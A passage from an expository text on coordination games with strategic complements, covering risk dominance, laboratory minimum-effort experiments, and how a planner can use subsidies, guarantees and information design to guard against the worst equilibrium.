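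Her partner can work this out, which gives him a reason to choose 4 at still lower numbers. In general, if players choose 4 whenever they see more than some number k, a player who sees exactly k gains at least 2k − 2 from choosing 4. This gain is positive whenever k is above 1, so the cutoff falls to 1. By the same argument from the other end, players choose 2 whenever they see less than 1. The argument does not depend on the size of the error, so even a tiny error leaves a single equilibrium.

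This equilibrium is often not the better one. Suppose r is 0.9:

| Own effort | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 9.6 |

Both partners see less than 1, so both choose 2 and get 3.8, although each would get 9.6 if both chose 4.

In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, we can predict the outcome by comparing what a player would lose if she alone left each equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger loss is called risk dominant, and players choose it when they are slightly uncertain. Here, she would lose 2.2 by leaving (2,2) and 1.8 by leaving (4,4), so (2,2) is risk dominant. If r were 1.1, the losses would be 1.8 and 2.2, and the partners would choose (4,4). At the original return of 1, the two losses are equal.

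These losses depend only on how a player's own choice affects her own payoff, so externalities don't change which equilibrium is selected. If the partners were rivals who each lost 6 for every unit of the other's effort, they would still end up at (4,4) when r is 1.1. Each would get −13.6 there, compared with −7.8 at (2,2). Slight uncertainty can therefore lead players to the worst equilibrium, whether it is the lowest or the highest.

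With more than two actions, the contagion may cycle instead of settling on one equilibrium. *Low-Rank Payoffs* cites a 2025 working paper by Veiel, which finds that for a class of two-player supermodular games, this depends on whether players who take turns improving their own payoffs can return to their starting actions. *Low-Rank Payoffs* proves that such a cycle needs at least six moves and at least three actions for each player, and that no cycle exists if each player's payoff is the product of a function of her own action and a function of the other's.

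### Talking beforehand

If the players can talk, it seems natural for them to agree on the best equilibrium. In *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1996) study which agreements survive when groups of players can communicate and change their plans together. As noted earlier, the highest equilibrium is coalition-proof when externalities are positive.

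Moreno and Wooders show that in two-player games, an agreement is coalition-proof only if no other correlated equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. In the effort game, this leaves only (4,4), because it gives both partners more than any other correlated equilibrium.

These results assume that players believe one another, but Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that they may have no reason to. A partner who plays 2 gets a payoff of 8 if the other plays 4, but only 4 if he plays 2. She therefore wants him to expect high effort from her whatever she intends to do, so he learns little from her promise to play 4. This problem arises from the same positive externality that makes (4,4) better for both partners.

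Experiments give some support to both views. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann) surveys laboratory work up to about 2006 on games whose equilibria can be ranked by payoff. In one such game, two players each choose between a safe action, which always pays 800, and a risky one, which pays 1,000 if both choose it and nothing otherwise. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross found that pairs often failed to reach the better equilibrium when they could not communicate. Pairs still failed fairly often when only one player could send a message, but not when both could.

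In that game, a player who chooses the safe action gets the same payoff whatever the other does, so she has no reason to mislead him. Clark, Kay and Sefton compared it with a version in which the safe action pays 900 if the other player takes the risk and 700 if he doesn't. In that version, a player who intends to play safe gains by talking the other into taking the risk. Their results supported Aumann's prediction that the effect of talk depends on whether the payoffs give players a reason to mislead each other.

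### What an experiment can test

Experiments can show whether people learn in the way that Theorem 8 assumes, and which equilibrium they reach when there are several. They cannot refute the payoff ranking, because Theorem 7 is a mathematical result about games with given payoffs, and anyone can check the ranking in a particular game from the payoff table. The experimenter controls only the monetary payoffs, so if participants also care about fairness or about beating the others, they are playing a different game from the one in the table.

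### Large groups and pairs

The best-known experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Participants each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating, and each received, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × the smallest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort.

This is a version of Bryant's model, and every common effort is again an equilibrium. The seven equilibria pay each player from $0.70, if everyone chooses 1, to $1.30, if everyone chooses 7. After each round, the participants learned the smallest effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarises what happened:

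| Group | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | $0.10 | 72% chose 1 within ten rounds |
| The same people, with free effort | $0 | 96% chose 7 by the fifth round |
| The same people, with the cost restored | $0.10 | 84% chose 1 within five rounds |
| Fixed pairs | $0.10 | 90% chose 7 within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | $0.10 | No clear trend |

Play moved toward the worst equilibrium in the large groups and toward the best in the fixed pairs. The participants had understood the payoffs, since nearly all chose 7 when effort was free. But that success didn't help them once effort became costly again.

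Group size matters because one player's low effort wastes any extra effort by the others. An extra unit of effort costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents, but only if everyone else does at least as much, so it is worth making only if the chance of that is more than half. Suppose a player thinks each of the others is 95% likely to do enough, independently. The extra unit is then worthwhile with one partner but not with 15, because the chance that all 15 do enough is only 46%.

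Crawford argues that the stability of the high equilibrium depends on how many people play together. If efforts can only be 1 or 2 and players meet in random pairs, the high equilibrium persists as long as more than half the population chooses 2. If the whole population plays together, one person choosing 1 is enough to make 1 the better choice for everyone else.

Another advantage of fixed pairs is that a player can choose a high effort for a few rounds, accepting a lower payoff, to encourage her partner to follow. She has less reason to do so with a partner she won't meet again. In a similar two-action game that Devetag and Ortmann describe, Clark and Sefton found that 60% of players took the risky action in the first round when they knew their partner would stay the same, compared with 30% when they knew partners would change.

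Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also tested a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort and fell as a player's own effort moved away from it. In groups of 9 or 27, nearly every session ended at the equilibrium in which everyone chose the first round's median effort. Players' initial choices can therefore determine which equilibrium they reach, as they do in Neary's analysis. Devetag and Ortmann warn against comparing the two games too directly, because the median game also had much larger penalties for choices far from the group's and some negative payoffs.

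### Changing the cost of effort

In the minimum-effort game, Theorem 8 allows any outcome, so something else must explain why groups differ. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, tested whether the size of the losses from a mismatch matters. Pairs of students chose efforts from 110 to 170, and each received, in cents,

the smaller effort − c × own effort.

For any c between 0 and 1, a player's best reply is to match her partner's effort, so changing c within this range does not change the best replies or the pure equilibria. It does change how much she loses by not matching, which is c if she does one unit more than her partner and 1 − c if she does one unit less. If efforts could only be 1 or 2, the low equilibrium would be risk dominant when c is above 1/2, and the high one when c is below 1/2.

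Goeree and Holt ran three sessions with an effort cost c of 1/4 and three with c at 3/4. Each session had ten participants, who changed partners every round for ten rounds. Average effort started near the middle of the range at both costs and then diverged, averaging 159 at the lower cost and 126 at the higher cost over the last three rounds. All three lower-cost sessions ended with higher average effort than any higher-cost session, which would happen one time in 20 if cost had no effect. Sessions with the same cost still varied a good deal, with the higher-cost ones ending at averages of 112, 131 and 135.

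To extend risk dominance to larger groups and more efforts, Goeree and Holt use a potential function. This is a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's own payoff whenever she alone changes her strategy. For n players in the minimum-effort game, it is the smallest effort minus c times the sum of all efforts. If everyone chooses e, it equals

e × (1 − nc).

The game's potential is largest at the highest effort if nc, the number of players times the cost of effort, is below 1, and at the lowest effort if nc is above 1. In van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's game with costly effort, c is effectively 1/2, so nc is between 7 and 8 for groups of 14 to 16 and exactly 1 for pairs. This fits the collapse of effort in the large groups and the lack of a trend in pairs with changing partners.

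Goeree and Holt also tried groups of three, with one session at each cost. When c was 1/10, efforts rose to the upper limit and stayed there after the seventh round. When c was 1/2, they fell. So three players can coordinate well even without communication if the cost of effort is low enough.

The potential function can be applied to the original effort game too, where it is

xy + x + y − cost of x − cost of y

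for efforts x and y. It equals 4 at all three equilibria, so it doesn't favour any of them. A slightly higher return on effort would favour (4,4), and a slightly lower one would favour (2,2). But even a clear prediction of this kind describes a tendency. Pure potential maximisation would put everyone in Goeree and Holt's pairs at 110 or 170, which is not what happened. They get closer with a version that allows for random errors. Once they had fitted the size of the errors to the data, it gave averages of 154 and 126, against the observed 159 and 126.

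### Does complementarity help people converge?

A better test of Theorem 8 needs a game for which its prediction is precise. Chen and Gazzale's *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* used a game with a single equilibrium and varied how close the game was to being supermodular. The experiment had 324 participants across 27 sessions of 60 rounds each.

In the game, player 1 produces a good, and this harms player 2. Player 1 names the price per unit that player 2 receives as compensation, and player 2 names the price per unit that player 1 pays as a tax. Both choose whole numbers from 0 to 40, and then player 1 decides how much to produce. Each player also pays a penalty proportional to the square of the gap between the two prices. In equilibrium, both name 16.

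Player 1 always does best by matching player 2's price. Player 2's best reply depends on the size of her penalty, which Chen and Gazzale call β. When β is below 20, she wants to name a lower price when player 1 names a higher one. When β is at least 20, her best reply no longer falls, and the game is supermodular. The table shows how often players were within 1 of the equilibrium price in the last 20 rounds, with player 1's penalty held constant:

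| Player 2's penalty (β) | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 18 | 46% | 61% |
| 20 | 48% | 58% |
| 40 | 44% | 65% |

Players came much closer to equilibrium when the game was supermodular or nearly so. The differences between parameter values just below the supermodularity threshold (18), at it (20) and well above it (40) were not statistically significant, so a game that narrowly fails the test for supermodularity may converge just as well in practice. This agrees with the theory, in which complementarity is sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

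Convergence was also far from complete. When β is exactly 20, player 2 does best by naming 16 whatever price player 1 names, yet players in that role named exactly 16 only 28% of the time. At this β, a player one unit away from equilibrium lost only about half a cent as player 1 and 1.4 cents as player 2. People who make random errors or ignore tiny gains don't satisfy the conditions of Theorem 8, and 60 rounds may also be too few for the theorem's limits on eventual play to apply.

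This game has only one equilibrium, so we can't learn from it how people choose among several. Chen and Gazzale mention an earlier study by Cox and Walker that included a duopoly with three equilibria, an unstable one in the middle and two at the limits of the firms' outputs. Participants didn't settle on any of them, though in another type of duopoly they learned to play a stable equilibrium after a few rounds.

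### How common is coordination failure?

Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that failure to reach the best equilibrium is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Many economists took the early experiments to mean that groups usually fail.

They don't dispute the original result. Several other teams repeated the minimum-effort game with groups of 6 to 14 and saw the same collapse. But fairly small changes often prevented it:

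- Blume and Ortmann let participants send a simple message about the effort they intended to choose, and groups quickly moved to the best equilibrium.
- Weber started with small groups that had coordinated well and added members slowly, telling each newcomer about the group's history. High effort then survived in larger groups.
- Brandts and Cooper raised the payoff from the best equilibrium without changing the payoff from the worst, and more groups succeeded.
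- Berninghaus and Ehrhart spread the same total earnings over more rounds, which made it cheaper to try a high effort. This helped, although groups didn't fully reach the best equilibrium.

In an experiment by Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio, participants in groups of eight played 75 two-person games with changing partners. Two players who both chose the risky action got 1 each, a player who chose it alone got nothing, and the safe action paid x, which changed at random from round to round. The safe equilibrium is risk dominant when x is above 1/2. Yet when x was above 1/2, players chose the risky action 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% of the time in the last ten.

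Risk dominance predicts the opposite, so it can't be a general rule for how people choose between equilibria. It predicted choices better in Goeree and Holt's experiment, where each participant faced the same payoffs in every round. Changing the payoffs each time may have led Rankin's participants to look for a principle that worked in every game, and "choose the equilibrium that is better for both" is easy to find.

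The experiments suggest that large groups usually do badly in the minimum-effort game without help, and that modest help is often enough. Devetag and Ortmann argue that groups outside the laboratory can often talk, watch one another and try again, all of which helped in experiments. That is plausible for a team at work, but less so for thousands of depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a bank. They also acknowledge that researchers had rarely checked how closely their games matched real situations, and that a summary of experiments can't show how common failure is.

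## Planning for the worst equilibrium

A planner, such as an employer or a government, can often change a game's payoffs but can't choose which equilibrium the players reach. Groups in experiments sometimes settle on the worst one. A cautious planner may therefore pick the policy whose worst equilibrium is best. Economists call this a maximin rule, because it maximises the minimum.

The lowest equilibrium can also be a prediction of what players will do. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, cite a 1994 argument by Cooper that players stick to their past actions unless switching is the only choice they can justify. Players who have been doing little then end up at the lowest equilibrium. Graham and Pelican (2021), in *Scenario Sampling for Large Supermodular Games*, make a similar assumption when they estimate payoffs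 from data, which is that the lowest equilibrium occurred wherever a game has several.

Strategic complements make the worst equilibrium easy to identify. In other games, the planner might have to find every equilibrium and weigh one player's low effort against another's. With complements, starting every player at the lowest effort and repeatedly applying best replies leads to the equilibrium in which every player does least. This is the worst equilibrium for a planner who wants more effort, whatever weight each player's effort gets. It is also the worst for a planner who cares about the players' payoffs, as long as externalities are positive. A planner who wants less of something, such as withdrawals from a bank, should plan for the highest equilibrium instead.

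### A subsidy in the effort game

Suppose a planner wants to move the partners in the effort game away from (2,2). A player who adds one unit of effort at either (2,2) or (3,3) loses 0.5, so a subsidy just above 0.5 per unit of effort removes both equilibria and leaves (4,4) and (5,5).

The planner must pay this subsidy in every equilibrium, including when the partners would have chosen (4,4) anyway. The bill is just over 4 at (4,4) and just over 5 at (5,5). Half of the bill at (4,4) is for the first two units of effort, which the partners would have supplied without help. Paying only for the third and fourth units reduces the bill to just over 2. Paying only player 1 for those units halves it again, because player 2 raises his effort when she raises hers.

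A temporary subsidy would be cheaper still, since (4,4) remains an equilibrium after the payments stop. But (2,2) then becomes an equilibrium again, and the large groups in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiments returned to low effort once effort was no longer free.

### A guarantee to one player

The planner can also promise to compensate player 1 if player 2 lets her down. If she chooses 4, she receives slightly more than 2 when player 2 chooses 2, and slightly more than 0.5 when he chooses 3. Deleting dominated strategies still leaves each player with efforts from 2 to 4, and player 1's payoffs are then:

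| Player 1's effort | Player 2 plays 2 | Player 2 plays 3 | Player 2 plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 4, without the guarantee | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 4, with the guarantee | just over 4 | just over 6.5 | 10 |

With the guarantee, 4 is best for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can work this out, and his best reply to 4 is 4. The partners end up at (4,4) and the planner pays nothing.

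With the guarantee, the game no longer has increasing differences, because player 1's gain from a fourth unit falls from just over 0.5 to just over 0 when player 2's action rises from 2 to 3. Single crossing still holds, so each player's best reply still rises with the other's action. Starting from (0,0), repeated best replies lead to (1,1), (2,2), (4,2) and then (4,4).

A smaller promise also works if the players reason through more steps. The planner could offer player 1 slightly more than 0.5 if she chooses 3 and player 2 chooses 2, and the same if she chooses 4 and he chooses 3. She then rules out 2, so he does too. She can then rule out 3, and so can he. The planner's maximum possible payment falls from just over 2 to just over 0.5.

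| Policy | Pure equilibria | Cost to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) | 0 |
| Subsidy to both on every unit | (4,4), (5,5) | just over 4 or 5 |
| Subsidy to both on the third and fourth units | (4,4) | just over 2 |
| Subsidy to player 1 on the third and fourth units | (4,4) | just over 1 |
| Guarantee to player 1 | (4,4) | 0 |

### What the guarantee needs

The planner has to observe both efforts. If player 2's effort were hidden, player 1 could collect the money at (4,4) by claiming that player 2 had chosen 2.

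Player 1 also has to believe that the planner will pay. If she thinks the chance is only one half, the promise is worth about 1 to her when player 2 chooses 2. An effort of 4 then gives her a payoff of about 3, less than the 4 she gets by matching him, so (2,2) remains an equilibrium. Deposit insurance faces the same problem. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2023) cites Philip Dybvig's warning that depositors may still run if they are unsure whether the central bank will always fund the banks.

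The planner needs to know the payoffs as well. Suppose player 2's fourth unit costs 1 more than the planner thinks. His best reply to 4 is then 3, so play ends at (4,3) and the planner pays just over 0.5. If player 1's costs are higher than expected, the promise may be too small to change her action. The planner can allow for this by promising more, which costs nothing as long as player 2 responds as expected.

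Finally, player 2 has to know about the guarantee. If he doesn't, he may stay at 2 while player 1 moves to 4, and the planner has to pay. Economists call such schemes "divide and conquer" because they win over one player first and use her to bring in the next. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that such offers can arise in equilibrium when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and a player who gets an unexpected offer doesn't change his beliefs about the others' offers.

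Divide and conquer can treat identical players differently. If the planner subsidises only player 1's third and fourth units, player 1 gets just over 11 at (4,4) and player 2 gets 10. The survey *Contracting for Coordination* discusses how a planner's concern about which equilibrium will occur can lead to such inequality.

### Designing information for the worst equilibrium

Sometimes a planner can't change payoffs but can decide what the players learn about them. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi study this problem in supermodular games with two actions, where the planner wants players to choose the high action but expects them to play the lowest equilibrium.

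In their main example, two players each decide whether to invest. Investing costs player 1 7 and player 2 8. An investor earns 3 if the other player also invests, and another 9 if economic conditions are good, which has a probability of one half. Staying out pays 0, and investing pays:

| | Bad conditions, other stays out | Bad conditions, other invests | Good conditions, other stays out | Good conditions, other invests |
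|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −7 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| Player 2 | −8 | −5 | 1 | 4 |

The planner commits in advance to a rule for what to tell each player, and the players know the rule. If the planner could also choose the equilibrium, the best rule would always tell player 1 to invest. It would tell player 2 to invest whenever conditions are good and 80% of the time when they are bad. On average, 1.9 players would invest. But under the same rule, both players staying out is also an equilibrium, because neither wants to invest alone.

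A planner who expects the worst equilibrium can achieve less than one who expects the best. Suppose the planner gives good news whenever conditions are good and half the time when they are bad. After good news, conditions are good with probability 2/3. Investing together then earns players 1 and 2 an average of 2 and 1, respectively, while investing alone loses them an average of 1 and 2. So if the news is public, both staying out is still an equilibrium.

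Private messages can remove that equilibrium. The planner secretly puts the players in a random order, with player 1 first two thirds of the time. Imagine that each player expects the other to invest only if the other comes earlier in the order. Their expected payoffs from investing are then:

- player 1: 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0;
- player 2: 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0.

If the planner gives good news slightly less often when conditions are bad, both become positive.

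To keep the players unsure of their places, the planner draws a random whole number, 0 or higher, and tells each player that number plus her place in the order. In a small share of the cases where conditions are good, the planner instead tells both players "1". The random number is spread so widely that a player who sees 1 is almost certain that conditions are good, so she invests whatever the other does. A player who sees 2 knows that the other has almost certainly seen 1 or 3. The calculation above shows that a player who sees 2 should invest even if the other would invest only after seeing 1. The same argument then applies to players who see 3, 4 and so on.

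With this rule, the planner can get the average number of investors as close to 1.5 as desired, even in the worst equilibrium. Morris and colleagues prove that no rule does better.

The general condition, sequential obedience, requires a random order of players in which each player told to take the high action wants to do so, even if she expects only the players before her to take it. The paper's first theorem shows that, if in at least one state the high action is best for everyone whatever the others do, an outcome can be the lowest equilibrium under some information rule essentially when it satisfies sequential obedience and players told to take the low action want to comply.

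Their second theorem describes the best rule when the game has a potential function, the players aren't too different, and the planner doesn't favour some players' actions too strongly over others'. Under this rule, all players take the same action. They take the high action in every state where this gives at least as high a potential as everyone taking the low one, and in as many other states as possible without making the average potential lower than if everyone always took the low action.

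These plans depend on players keeping their messages private. If players might share them, Morris and colleagues show that the planner can do no better than a public signal. In the example, player 1 will invest alone only if the chance of good conditions is above 7/9, so using a public signal reduces the average number of investors to about 1.29. The first theorem also doesn't fully extend to games with more than two actions, such as the effort game. A version of sequential obedience is still necessary there, but nobody has shown in general that it is sufficient.

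### Releasing information over time

When players act once, planning for the worst reduces the number of investors from 1.9 to 1.5. Koh and colleagues show that a planner can close such gaps when players act repeatedly but can revise their actions only at random moments. Their model has a very large number of identical players with two actions and strategic complements, and all information is public.

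The planner says nothing as long as players keep moving to the high action. If too many move away, the planner releases a signal that will probably make everyone slightly more optimistic but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. For example, a signal could raise the believed chance of good conditions from 50% to 51%, or lower it to 40%. Beliefs have to average 50%, so the good news arrives 10 times out of 11.

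When players are already close to finding the high action best whatever the others do, one piece of good news is enough to convince them that it is. Anyone thinking of abandoning the high action therefore expects later players to return to it, and so prefers to stay with it. Players with slightly more pessimistic beliefs can expect good news to bring them to this point, so they stay as well. Repeating the argument covers every situation in which the high action would be worthwhile if all later players chose it. In equilibrium, nobody abandons the high action, so the planner never has to release the promised signal.

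Koh and colleagues prove that the worst equilibrium under this policy can come as close as desired to the best one achievable under any public information policy. The planner also has almost no reason to break the promise, because even bad news leaves beliefs high enough for the policy to keep working. If players are initially too pessimistic to take the high action whatever they expect others to do, the planner has to release precise information immediately.

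The delays between players' moves are essential because, if players could change their actions at any moment, they might all switch to the low action together before the planner could respond. The players must also keep reasoning correctly about one another after unexpected moves, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge is arguably a stronger assumption than in one-shot games.

### Choosing whom to treat in a network

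A planner with a limited budget may have to decide whom to help. Consider Neary's six-player network again, in which each player chooses b only if more than 60% of her neighbours do. The planner can pay two players enough to make them choose b whatever their neighbours do. Everyone playing b is already an equilibrium, so a planner who expects the best equilibrium would pay nobody. A planner who expects the worst starts with everyone else at a and sees how far b spreads:

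| Players the planner pays | Players who choose b in the lowest equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2 and 6 | 1, 2, 3 and 6 |
| 4 and 6 | All six |

The best choice leaves out player 2, even though she has the most neighbours. Players 4 and 6 bring in players 5 and 1, and together they persuade player 2, who brings in player 3.

*Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (Wang, 2024) develops a method for larger networks with uncertain payoffs. Each person decides whether to adopt something, such as a loan, and benefits more from adopting if her neighbours do too. The planner knows the network and people's characteristics, but not each person's private taste. Wang estimates payoffs from data on earlier choices, then looks for the treatment plan with the highest take-up in the lowest equilibrium.

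Wang proves that with complementarity, everyone's chance of adopting is lowest in the lowest equilibrium. The usual method of iterating best replies from below finds this equilibrium. Adding up the chances there gives the exact expected number of adopters in the worst case. Without complementarity, different people could have their lowest chances in different equilibria, and the sum of those chances would then be lower than the total in any actual equilibrium.

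Trying every possible set of people would take too long, so Wang uses a greedy algorithm, which treats one person at a time and always chooses whoever adds most to take-up in the lowest equilibrium. This may miss the best plan. In Neary's network, paying player 2, 4 or 6 alone gets two players to choose b. If the algorithm breaks this tie by choosing player 2, it can reach only four players with its second choice. Wang derives a limit on how far the algorithm's plan can fall short of the best one.

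Wang applied the method to data on microfinance in 43 Indian villages and found strategic complementarity in 16 of them. In those villages, the method's plans raised an estimated welfare measure based on take-up by an average of 116%, with a range of 20% to 270%, compared with the plan a local organisation had used. The worst equilibrium under the new plans was also better than the best equilibrium under the organisation's plan. These are predictions from the estimated model, since nobody carried out the new plans.

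### When worst-case planning costs too much

A planner who follows the maximin rule ignores how likely the worst equilibrium is. Suppose the planner could cap effort at 2 in the effort game and pay each partner 0.1. The only equilibrium would then be (2,2), with a payoff of 4.1 each. Without the cap, each partner gets 4 in the lowest equilibrium, so the planner would choose the cap even if the partners were almost certain to reach (4,4) without it and get 10 each.

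A planner who can estimate the risk of ending up at (2,2) can compare it with the cost of preventing that outcome. Moving the partners from (2,2) to (4,4) raises their combined payoff by 12, before any subsidy. If the planner treats the subsidy as a pure cost and expects the partners to play (4,4) with it, paying 4 is worthwhile only if the chance of (2,2) without it is at least one in three. For the version that costs 1, a chance of one in twelve is enough. The guarantee is worthwhile at almost any risk, provided its conditions hold.

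In the investment example, one rule gives 1.9 investors in its best equilibrium and none in its worst, while the other gives almost 1.5 in either case. A planner who wants to maximise the average number of investors does better with the first rule if its best equilibrium has more than about a 79% chance of occurring. That probability is more plausible for two people who work together regularly than for a large group of strangers.

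Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, also allow for planners who expect the best equilibrium or something between the best and the worst. The exact degree of pessimism may not matter. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, studies a large class of contracts and finds a single scheme that is best for every planner more pessimistic than one who expects players to reach the equilibrium with the highest potential (potential maximisation).

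In the effort game, a planner who accepts that assumption needs to spend very little. All three equilibria have the same potential, so a subsidy of 0.01 per unit is enough to favour (4,4), at a cost of 0.08. But (2,2) is still an equilibrium, and if the partners play it anyway, the subsidy achieves nothing.
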